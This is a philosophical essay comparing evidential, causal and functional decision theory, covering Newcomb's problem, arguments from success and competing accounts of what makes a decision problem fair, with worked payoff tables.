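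The best decision procedure also depends on what the world is like. MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that followers of all three theories would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. He replies that it depends on the facts. In a world where people burn FDT agents at the stake, he would hope that she followed anything else, and if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. Her parents may welcome the news that she follows EDT, because EDT agents refrain from smoking and people who refrain seldom have the gene, but teaching her EDT would not remove the gene. Hoping that she follows a theory corresponds to the measure of average wealth, and teaching it to her corresponds to imposition.

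MacAskill adds that no sensible person would follow any of the three theories as a procedure, because the calculations would take years and people do better with rough rules. This is a fair point against treating FDT, or either of its rivals, as practical advice.

His most serious objection is that calling FDT superior on the classic cases begs the question. Causalists say that two-boxing maximises expected utility, so scoring theories by expected utility has the same flaw as the "expected return" premise in Wells's first reconstruction. The objection holds against anyone who uses the classic cases to persuade causalists. It has less force against an engineer who wants an agent that ends up with more money, whether or not philosophers call it rational.

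Schwarz makes a similar distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. An agent who already faces a blackmail demand, or stands in front of two transparent boxes, does better by following CDT. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts the different situations they get into, which would matter to an engineer building an agent for a lifetime of choices. When a reader objected, Schwarz replied that he doesn't regard average success in a population as an adequate test. He would compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and on that test CDT generally beats FDT. He added that he could not prove his test was more adequate.

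### Dominance is not neutral

A causalist may think that averages are unnecessary here, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. In decision-theoretic terms, two-boxing dominates one-boxing, and it seems that anyone should be able to accept this argument without first adopting a theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the argument is independent of CDT. Saying that one act is better "whatever is in the box" involves imagining that the act changes while the contents stay the same. A CDT agent imagines alternatives this way, but an FDT agent does not. They think each method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance.

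Their claim is easier to check if we write out the payoffs with different columns:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The amounts are the same as in the usual table, but two-boxing no longer dominates. If the predictor is infallible, the second column disappears and one-boxing dominates. If the predictor is 99% accurate, neither act dominates, and the agent has to weight the columns by their probabilities.

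Both sides agree that dominance reasoning works only when the columns are independent of the act, but Greene notes that causalists require causal independence and evidentialists require evidential independence. The causalist rejects the table above because the contents of the box are already fixed, so the agent's choice makes the predictor right or wrong. The evidentialist rejects the table with "full" and "empty" as its columns because the choice is evidence about whether the box is full. Each side's theory gives it a principled reason for its own columns.

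Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they say that the causalist is imagining something impossible, namely that the agent's body takes one box while its decision function still outputs "take both". Schwarz answers that causalists can instead imagine that the decision function outputs "take one box" and that the predictor has made a mistake, which is possible with any fallible predictor. This reply shows that the causalist's way of imagining alternatives is coherent, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to use it.

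Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is better to judge theories by how much utility they tend to achieve in practice. But thought experiments have no actual results to observe, and working out what each agent would achieve requires one of the measures above. MacAskill makes the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's scores that they make to dominance.

### Wealth and wealth creation

Causalists who score acts by their gain over the alternative still need to say how rationality relates to success. They can't say that rational people tend to end up rich, because they think the opposite happens in Newcomb's problem. In Gallow's dialogue, the two-boxer Chloe considers denying that rationality and success are connected, but finds this too drastic and looks for a better account of how they relate.

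Chloe begins by asking how a player would do over many rounds of the same choice. If the predictor is 90% reliable, a two-boxer can expect the boxes to hold an average of $101,000 per round, and she takes all of it. A one-boxer can expect them to hold $901,000, and she takes $900,000. Chloe proposes that a choice is irrational if the chooser should expect that the alternative would have earned more over the same rounds. By that standard, one-boxing is irrational, because two-boxing would have earned $1,000 more per round, while two-boxing is not.

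Chloe's opponent Erica reminds her of a game with a black door and a white door. The predictor, which is 80% reliable in this game, puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to choose. A player who always opens the black door makes an average of $20 a round, while the white door would have paid an average of $80 in the same rounds. The same holds with the colours reversed, so Chloe's proposal makes both choices irrational.

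Chloe then tries to give both players the same opportunities by fixing how often the money is behind each door and asking how other strategies would do. This fails because the predictor could not stay 80% reliable if a player changed strategy while the money stayed where it was, so the comparison would be between a predictable player and an unpredictable one.

She finally gives up on equal opportunities and compares how much each choice wastes. The loss of an act A is

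loss(A) = Σ P(s | A) [u(alternative, s) − u(A, s)],

the average amount by which the alternative would have beaten A in the states that tend to go with A. An act is irrational if the alternative has a smaller loss. One-boxing has a loss of $1,000 and two-boxing a loss of −$1,000, which is a gain. Each door has a loss of $60, so the player may open either. Chloe concludes that rationality shows itself in long-run wealth *creation*, and not in long-run wealth.

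Chloe compares Erica to an heir. We judge an heir's wisdom as an investor by what he did with his fortune and what it would have become if he had invested differently, not by the fact that he inherited it. Erica objects that her fortune rose by $1,000,000 in the game and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe replies that the producers could have paid the million into Erica's account the day before, without telling her. The game would be the same in every way that matters, but Erica's choice would have added nothing to her fortune.

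The price of this view appears in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, now 90% reliable, expected the player to take Y, and otherwise it is empty. The results are:

| | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe's rule requires her to take X because it has the smaller loss. She then makes half as much as Erica, who takes Y. A causalist can again reply that Erica had more money in front of her. But Chloe also does worse than she would have done by taking Y in her own rounds. In Newcomb's problem, she could at least say that nobody in her position could have done better. Here she has to say that it is rational to give up, for certain, $10 on average because a person who took Y would be giving up more. That argument compares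 her own long run with somebody else's, which she called unfair at the start.

Chloe accepts the result and says that being rational can make a person poor. Causalists don't have to agree with her, since there are other versions of CDT for games like this one. One of them would have the player take X seven-eighths of the time, but this earns only $11.25 a round, and Erica can still ask why anyone would settle for that when Y pays $20. The distinction between creating and receiving wealth doesn't persuade Erica either. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 behind didn't cause the million to be there, but she thinks she deserves credit for the million anyway, because leaving the $1,000 was good evidence of it.

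### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander tries to find a measure that applies to all theories alike. He rejects the two averages that correspond to EDT and CDT, because they grade acts and not theories, and because each belongs to one of the rivals. He takes the position of a policy-maker who could influence how people decide, perhaps through education or regulation, and wants to know which theory to promote. His measure is

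E(U(d)),

the average utility there would be if an intervention made everyone in the population follow theory *d*. It is the imposition measure from the table above in general form.

He then proves what follows from two assumptions. One is that agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to consider. The other is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. In symbols,

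U(a, d) = U(a) for every act *a* and theory *d*.

The second assumption would fail if, for example, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy, whatever they ended up doing.

Under these assumptions, everyone has the same correct beliefs about the population, so EDT and CDT each lead everyone to a single act. CDT then does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to a single act, including EDT. If a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to, the average utility under the theory is the average utility if everyone did that act, and CDT by definition selects the act for which this average is highest.

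The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of CDT, because once theories can make a difference only through acts, the policy-maker's measure becomes the formula that CDT agents use. An evidentialist may also object to the beliefs that EDT agents have to use. Sjölander counts these beliefs as correct if they match the statistics of the population before the intervention. In the smoking lesion problem, this standard is open to Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that the link between smoking and cancer would vanish in a population of EDT agents.

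Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory (PDT), under which agents maximise their own expected utility instead of the population's average. He proves that under the same assumptions no theory does better. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, and score a good result as 1 and a bad one as 0. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits them and the average is 1. But the comparison is uneven, because a PDT agent must know exactly what each act would bring it to have correct beliefs, while a CDT agent only has to know the averages. PDT scores higher because its followers know more, and a CDT agent with the same knowledge would act in the same way.

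Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. Sjölander supposes that the predictor may notice things that an agent's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or activity in the brain. The theory then influences the prediction, and the prediction influences how much money the agent gets, whatever the agent goes on to do. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. The average under theory *d* is

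E(U(d)) = x · P(two-boxing under d) + z · (1 − P(two-box prediction under d)).

CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. (Sjölander once writes "CDT or EDT" for the two-boxing theories, but his equation shows that he means CDT or PDT.) Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box prediction. Subtracting one average from the other gives

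E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ,

so CDT wins only if Δ is less than x/z. At the usual stakes, this is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If switching everyone from EDT to CDT made a two-box prediction just one percentage point more likely, the average person would lose $10,000 from the opaque box and gain $1,000 from the other.

Lewis found the same threshold, x/z, for the evidential agent, but that agent compares it with how much more often two-boxers are predicted to two-box than one-boxers are. This gap depends on who gets which prediction at present, whereas Δ measures what would change if people adopted another theory. A predictor that relies on age and education could be very accurate even if Δ were zero. By the policy-maker's measure, EDT agents would then give up $1,000 for no gain. Greene discusses the extreme case, in which the prediction is made before the agent is born. He thinks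 that such a test can't measure the effects of the agent's decision theory, and that a one-boxer's success would reflect well only on whatever produced the agent.

Sjölander doesn't score FDT separately, but his result applies to it. If all one-boxing theories have the same effect on the predictor, FDT ties with EDT whenever its followers take one box. They may not always do so. MacAskill points out that a predictor could succeed just by knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Since this predictor doesn't model the agent's reasoning, an FDT agent would presumably take both boxes. MacAskill considers this an embarrassment for a theory whose appeal rests on one-boxing. By the policy-maker's measure it is an advantage, because changing an agent's theory wouldn't change their nationality, and so wouldn't change the prediction. FDT's choices may not always be best by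 this measure, though, because a predictor could also detect a side effect of a theory, such as a nervous glance, without modelling anyone's reasoning.

A theory that recommends randomizing between one box and both can do slightly better than one that always recommends the same choice. Suppose an agent two-boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor predicts two-boxing with probability *p*². At the usual stakes, the best value of *p* is 0.0005, or once in 2,000 games. This agent averages 25 cents more per game than one who always takes one box. Randomizing helps only if the chance of a two-box prediction rises slowly when *p* is small and faster as *p* grows.

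Sjölander presents U(a, d) = U(a) as a technical assumption, but a tester could use it as a condition for a fair problem, requiring that a theory affect the outcome only through the act it selects. The smoking lesion problem satisfies the condition. Newcomb's problem fails it if the predictor reacts to the agent's theory, and so do the transparent version and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver reads the traveller's face. CDT agents had the lower average wealth in those three problems. If they are excluded, no theory that gives everyone the same advice can beat CDT by the policy-maker's measure. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, including predicted behaviour. All three problems meet this condition.

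## Fairness as equal opportunity, and cases where evidential agents end up poorer

Wells would call Newcomb's problem unfair whether or not the predictor looks at the agent's theory, because the agents compared don't have an equal opportunity to succeed. His condition requires that, for every possible circumstance *K*,

P(K | the agent follows theory 1) = P(K | the agent follows theory 2).

Circumstances are Lewis's dependency hypotheses, so Newcomb's problem has two, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers find the box full 99% of the time and two-boxers 1% of the time, so the problem fails the equal-opportunity condition. Bluecomb also fails it, because the observer favours blue eyes.

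Wells's example of a problem that passes is a coin toss. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. People who take it for free gain an average of $1,000, and people who buy it lose an average of $2,000. Both groups find the cheque half the time, so the buyers end up poorer only because of their decision.

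EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking this box for free, so the coin toss can't distinguish them. No problem with a single choice can both meet the equal-opportunity condition and make EDT and CDT disagree, as long as the agents' probabilities match the real frequencies. If people who do *a* face the same mix of circumstances as everyone else, doing *a* is no evidence about the circumstances, and the evidential and causal formulas give the same number. To make the theories disagree under equal opportunity, a tester needs a game in which the agent learns something before it chooses.

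### Betting against the Yankees

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed such a game in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their baseball games. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams, on these terms:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether it will win. An EDT agent that expects to win prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees. If it expects to lose, it prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that a CDT agent ignores the message because it has no effect on the game, always bets on the Yankees, and gains an average of 70 cents.

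Ahmed and Price objected that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that they can affect the past. They also objected that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong population of acts. Wells accepts that the case fails, and his explanation makes the second objection clear. Among agents who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and those who bet on the Yankees get $1. Among agents who hear that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors lose less. The Red Sox bettors fall behind overall only because nine times out of ten they hear that they will lose. (This pattern is called Simpson's paradox: one group does better in every category but worse in total.) Before the agent hears the message, EDT does not advise betting on the Red Sox, and after it, the agent has no reason to expect the Yankees bet to pay more.

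The causal agent's 70 cents are also doubtful. Suppose the agent hears that it will lose, and is confident that it will bet on the Yankees. It can infer that the Red Sox will win, so it should switch. But once it is confident that it will bet on the Red Sox, it should switch back for the same reason, so it can't count on betting on the Yankees every time.

### The Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells's own game goes back to the cheque, the invoice and the fair coin. After the coin has determined what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. The predictor then sets a light according to both the contents and the forecast:

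| | Expected to buy | Expected to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On or off, by a second coin toss | On |
| Invoice in the box | Off | On or off, by a second coin toss |

The agent can look at the light before it decides about the box. If it would rather decide without looking, it must pay $2,000.

The contents and the forecast are unrelated, but both influence the light, so for anyone who has seen the light, learning about one gives evidence about the other. Similarly, suppose a car won't start because it has either a flat battery or an empty tank. The two faults are unrelated, but a driver who knows that the car won't start and finds the battery charged can conclude that the tank is empty.

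Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the agent sees the light on. If it buys the box, the predictor expected it to, and the light could then be on only if the box contains the cheque. Buying therefore brings a certain $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, the probability of the cheque is two-thirds, which is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain invoice, whereas buying it leaves a one-third chance of the cheque. The averages are:

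| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent that looks at the light will buy the box whatever it sees. This is Simpson's paradox again, because the light is on for only a quarter of buyers but three-quarters of non-buyers. The agent can work this out before looking. Looking is free, but the agent expects to lose $2,000 if it looks. If it pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, it will take the box for free and expects $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so it pays the fee.

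A CDT agent reasons that taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it, whatever the box contains. It knows the light won't change its mind, so it has no reason to pay the fee. On average, the CDT agent gains $1,000 and the EDT agent loses $1,000, although both find the cheque half the time. An FDT agent should do as well as the CDT agent, because the coin doesn't depend on its decision procedure either.

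At these stakes, the result holds only if the predictor is at least about 96.8% accurate. Wells repeats the calculation with a 99% accurate predictor. With the light on, buying is worth about $2,900 and taking the box for free about $2,700. With the light off, buying is worth about −$3,700 and taking the box for free about −$3,900. With a 90% accurate predictor, the EDT agent would look at the light, take the box for free and earn as much as the CDT agent.

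This game differs from Arntzenius's in its fee. EDT's critics no longer have to combine what the agent believes before the message with what it does afterwards. When it pays, the EDT agent expects to lose $1,000 and knows that a CDT agent can expect to gain $1,000.

Paying to avoid information doesn't by itself make an agent poor. In another of Wells's games, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to. An EDT agent would take both boxes if it looked, whatever it saw, so it will pay up to $799,000 not to look and then take only the opaque box. If the fee is small, it still ends up far richer than a CDT agent. In the Newcomb Coin Toss, by contrast, the fee only protects the EDT agent from its own later choice.

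Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice and should be abandoned. He offers two-boxers the retort that Lewis looked for and failed to find, which is to ask "why ya poor?" when the game is fair. This is consistent with Lewis's proof because the proof concerned games in which the predictor rewards a particular choice in advance, and nobody does that in Wells's case.

### If the agent could bind itself

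An evidentialist can answer that the EDT agent knows from the start that the best plan is to look at the light and take the box for free anyway. If it could commit to that plan, it would do as well as the CDT agent. Wells agrees that the two agents earn the same in a version where the agent writes its choices on a card and somebody else carries them out while it watches from a soundproof cell. His argument concerns the version without the card, in which the agent has strong evidence that it will do whatever seems rational once it has seen the light.

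Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that failures of this sort don't discredit a theory. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Eve values each piece at its fraction of the apple. If she accepts infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece determines whether she accepts infinitely many, so under both EDT and CDT she should accept each one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would keep most of the apple and stay in Eden. The three philosophers conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

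Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this into the general principle that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. This principle would let evidentialists keep the success argument for EDT while dismissing the counterexamples to it. An EDT agent that could bind itself would do well in the transparent Newcomb problem, in Arntzenius's bets and in the Newcomb Coin Toss. A CDT agent that could bind itself would still end up poor in a Newcomb problem where the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born.

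Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options, and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to agents who can't bind themselves, just as doing well with omniscience wouldn't excuse its bad advice to agents who aren't omniscient. He accepts only a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a particular theory if no theory can avoid it without binding. This doesn't protect EDT in Wells's game, because CDT avoids the loss without binding. Wells adds that EDT agents do worse than CDT agents even though neither can bind themselves, so the inability to bind can't explain the difference.

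These replies seem right, but they raise a problem for Wells. Eve's apple involves no predictor, and everyone who faces it has the same circumstances. A rule that made her accept the first 100 pieces and then stop would leave her much better off than CDT does. If one sound argument from success is enough to refute a theory, as Wells says of EDT, then Eve's apple may also refute CDT. Wells mentions such cases in a footnote and treats infinite sequences of choices as special. They may be, but that exception needs its own defence.

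Under Meacham's theory, agents follow the plan they would have chosen with their initial probabilities, and so avoid both losses. An evidentialist could switch to this theory, but would then leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem.

### Different beliefs about later choices

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. As Weatherson reports the argument, comparing the two agents is unfair because they have different evidence about something that matters when they decide whether to pay. The EDT agent knows that it will follow EDT later, while the CDT agent knows that it will follow CDT.

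Weatherson answers that this would also disqualify Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent thinks its box is empty and the EDT agent thinks its box is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the success argument fails in the case its supporters designed it for.

Ahmed could draw a finer distinction. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT and CDT agents agree on how much money to expect given each act, and disagree only about which act they will perform. In Wells's game, they expect different amounts given the same act. If they look at the light, the EDT agent expects to lose $2,000 and the CDT agent expects to gain $1,000, so by an evidentialist's standard they face different choices.

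But the agents disagree only because each correctly expects to follow its own theory. Someone who pays a friend to hide her car keys before a party may be acting sensibly, given how she expects to behave after a few drinks. She spends the money only because of how she would behave, so the expense still counts against that behavior. If foreseeing a mistake makes the comparison unfair, no sequence of choices can count against a theory whose followers correctly predict their own choices, which seems too lenient.

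In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) nevertheless side with Ahmed about Wells's game. They offer a case in which the agent isn't protecting itself from a later choice. Their title comes from Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because an agent who follows it manages the news instead of the facts.

John's kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First, they put him through two rounds in which a device shows a coloured light. If the coin landed heads, the light in each round is green with 90% probability and red with 10%, and these probabilities are reversed if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it will certainly show red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that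 he would make the same choice every time he saw red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, red is weaker evidence of tails, because this may be the second round and the light may be red only because he paid in the first. Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, to avoid a dispute about how people should reason when they can't tell two experiences apart. The probability of torture is then about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, so an EDT agent that cares much more about torture than about a dollar or two will pay.

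CDT and FDT agents keep their money, because nothing John does or decides can affect the coin. Agents who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and they end up slightly poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare paying to buying false migraine warnings so that each warning will be less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend buying them, because that doesn't change the risk of a migraine, but someone who had just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had bought false ones. On this account, John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

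This case is harder for an evidentialist to dismiss than Wells's. It needs no predictor, only a man who knows his own habits. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because the evidence comes from John's choice itself, not from a desire he could notice beforehand. An evidentialist can still reply that torture follows a smaller share of the red lights payers see, but that share is smaller only because payers create extra red lights, and it is hard to see why anyone who fears torture should care about it.

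### Coins and signals

Weatherson responds to Ahmed with a game of his own, in which he says the agents' beliefs don't differ in the way Ahmed complains about. A fair coin lands, and only the player, whom he calls Chooser, sees the result. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down". An opponent called Demon then guesses how the coin landed, and wants to guess correctly. Demon has already predicted Chooser's whole strategy, meaning what Chooser would say after heads and after tails, and it is almost never wrong. If the announcement tells it nothing about the coin, or surprises it, it guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

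| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory says Up, since the worst result of Up is 40 and Down always pays nothing. Demon knows this, so the theories can disagree only about tails. If Demon expects Up after tails as well, an announcement of Up gives it no information. It guesses at random, and Chooser gets an average of 34. If it expects Down after tails, it will take Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. The expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

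| | Demon expects Up | Demon expects Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Because Demon is almost certainly right, an EDT agent compares 34 with 44 and says Down. Its announcements therefore always reveal how the coin landed. The agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

It is less clear what CDT recommends, because neither row is better in both columns. All causal decision theorists choose a row that is better whatever the prediction, which is why they agree on Newcomb's problem. Weatherson finds four kinds of view about cases like this one, where each act is the better one if Demon expected it:

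- Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare the two results in which Demon is right, as EDT does. They say Down.
- Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett in effect add up each row. Up has 34 + 40 = 74 and Down has 22 + 44 = 66, so they say Up.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco think that either act is rational.
- James Joyce thinks that the answer depends on how likely the agent initially thought it was to choose each act.

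CDT is therefore a family of theories, and Weatherson sees no good reason to reserve the name for one member. He compares EDT with Gallow's version. With a reliable predictor, Gallow's rule is equivalent to the one Chloe reaches in his dialogue, which is to choose the act with the smaller loss. A follower of Gallow says Up however the coin lands, so Demon has to guess at random. The four results of saying Up are equally likely and average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. The causal theories of Arntzenius and Gustafsson average only 42, the same as EDT.

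If the success argument refutes CDT in Newcomb's problem, it should refute EDT here. But Weatherson doesn't want anyone to adopt Gallow's theory on this basis, and he shows why by replacing the payoff of 400 with *x*. As long as *x* is above zero, neither theory changes its advice. The EDT agent still averages 42, because Demon never guesses wrong after heads, while the follower of Gallow averages (108 + x) / 4. This is more than 42 only if *x* is above 60. If *x* is 50, for example, it is 39.5, so the EDT agent does better on average.

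Chooser can receive *x* only if the coin lands heads, and the theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Both theories ignore *x* at that point because Chooser can no longer receive it. Weatherson concludes that success arguments prove too much. They favour whichever theory an agent would have been best off adopting at the start, but EDT and Gallow's theory don't choose on that basis, so someone who defends EDT can't consistently use them. Weatherson leaves open whether these arguments are legitimate for theories that do evaluate whole policies, such as FDT. An FDT agent would say Up after tails when *x* is above 60 and Down when it is below, so it would get the higher average in both cases.

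The game would not satisfy Wells, however. The EDT agent does better than the follower of Gallow after tails, by 44 to 34. It falls behind overall because of heads, after which both agents say Up but face different Demons. The EDT agent's Demon knows that Up means heads, while the other agent's Demon has to guess. Neither agent can causally affect what Demon predicted, so the two have unequal opportunities, just as one-boxers and two-boxers do. This doesn't undermine Weatherson's argument, which is aimed at evidentialists who think such inequalities don't matter.

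### Who decides what counts as a circumstance?

Wells's condition favours CDT in single-choice problems. If everyone faces the same distribution of circumstances, the average payoff of an act is Σ P(K) u(a, K), which is the quantity CDT maximises. A CDT agent with accurate beliefs therefore does at least as well on average as its rivals, so the condition excludes every single-choice problem in which such an agent would end up poorer.

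Over a sequence of choices, CDT has no such guarantee. Eve's apple is one example, and Ahmed says he has found a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents and still end up poorer. So Wells has not simply defined fairness as whatever suits CDT. He has still drawn the boundary between an agent and its circumstances in causal terms, and the other theories suggest different boundaries:

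| What the agents must have in common | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb Coin Toss | Coins and signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of everything they can't cause | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| The information relevant to their choice | Fair | Unfair, according to Ahmed | Fair, according to Weatherson |
| The chances of everything that doesn't depend on their decision procedure | Fair | Fair | Fair |

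The first row allows only one problem, and CDT agents don't end up poorer in it. The second row allows Newcomb's problem, where EDT does well, and excludes Wells's game, where EDT does badly, but Weatherson's game still counts against EDT. The third row reflects the outlook of FDT, which gets the best available average in all three problems.

Even causalists may disagree about what an agent causally controls. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a participant deciding what to do can't tell whether they are the original person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal concludes that, given this uncertainty, CDT recommends one-boxing. The contents of the box are then no longer clearly beyond the agent's causal control.

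How much the lack of neutrality matters depends on what someone wants to prove. An evidentialist who judges theories by average wealth alone has to admit that EDT loses the Newcomb Coin Toss, whether or not they accept any condition about opportunities. Wells needs the condition only because he wants to count that result against EDT without counting Newcomb's problem against CDT. Functional decision theorists have no more reason than evidentialists to accept the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an agent can't choose which decision procedure it runs, it can choose which act it outputs, so rewarding it for a prediction of that act is not unfair.

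## Fairness as dependence on behaviour alone

Yudkowsky (2010) had drawn this line between procedures and acts seven years earlier, in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He was trying to show that CDT is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that its followers would sometimes prefer to run a different decision algorithm. For example, a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week will turn itself into a one-boxer. Yudkowsky thought this counted against CDT. But a powerful enough bully can make followers of any theory wish they followed a different one, so he had to specify which problems count against a theory.

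### The alphabetical box

His example of an unfair problem has two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. A superintelligence that can read minds will kill the agent's three-year-old daughter unless the agent chooses *by picking whichever label comes first in the alphabet*. If the agent takes box A because it has worked out that this will save her, she still dies, because the agent reasoned about consequences. An AI could save her by adding a line to its own code that makes it choose alphabetically for an hour on the relevant morning, but a human might well be unable to do the same. In a kinder version, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A if and only if it expects the agent to choose alphabetically.

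Agents that choose alphabetically do best here, but nobody concludes that choosing alphabetically is rational. Yudkowsky first calls a problem fair if he would count a bad result as evidence against the agent's rationality, provided that the agent does badly systematically and can foresee it. This definition can't persuade anyone who judges differently, and he shows that the two conditions aren't enough to establish irrationality. Suppose a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, which helps a little against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. A carrier who chews gum will predictably do worse than a non-carrier who doesn't, but chewing is still sensible because it lowers the risk of death in both groups.

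He settles on the condition that a problem be *decision-determined*, meaning that the mechanism that produces the outcome uses no fact about the agent except what it decides. The outcome may also depend on chance and the rest of the world, but not on the agent's genes, name or algorithm. Two agents that make the same decisions therefore have the same chance of each outcome, however they reached those decisions. In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on the agent's decision twice, once when the predictor fills the boxes and again when the agent picks them up. The predictor fills the opaque box for any agent it expects to take only that box, even one that chooses the first option in alphabetical order.

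Nozick's original version fails this test. In a footnote, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so a one-boxer who tosses a coin does worse than one who deliberates. Yudkowsky drops the footnote and makes the strong assumption that the predictor is equally reliable for every algorithm. If a predictor is right about 99% of careful reasoners and 60% of impulsive people, people who act in the same way face different odds. Most real judges of character are probably also more accurate about some kinds of people than others.

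Yudkowsky also considers the objection that decisions exist to have effects through acts, so paying agents for a *prediction* of their decision is as arbitrary as paying them to believe that the sky is green. He answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver would spend $20 on food and petrol to bring the traveller home, and she wants to know whether the traveller will then pay her $100. She isn't trying to reward irrationality, and people make similar predictions about each other all the time. But Yudkowsky concedes that this problem isn't strictly decision-determined either, because some people blush more easily than others, and some honestly believe they will pay and then don't. He calls such cases "decision-contaminated". His best evidence that predictions matter outside thought experiments is therefore a problem that doesn't quite meet his own condition. When he asks what use there is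 in objecting that real life is unfair, a causalist could reply that the same question applies to his condition.

### The definition in the FDT paper

Yudkowsky and Soares require more of a fair problem than dependence on behaviour. The agent must also have no false beliefs, and only its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand" may count. They say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all such problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it loses. They grant that it loses in some unfair problems. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. The second payment depends on behaviour, but the words "at hand" exclude it because that behaviour belongs to a different dilemma.

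In the main text they defend the condition against the objection that Newcomb's problem is just another alphabetical box. Alphabetising gives bad answers almost everywhere else, so "the problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation of its one success. Saying the same about one-boxing would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

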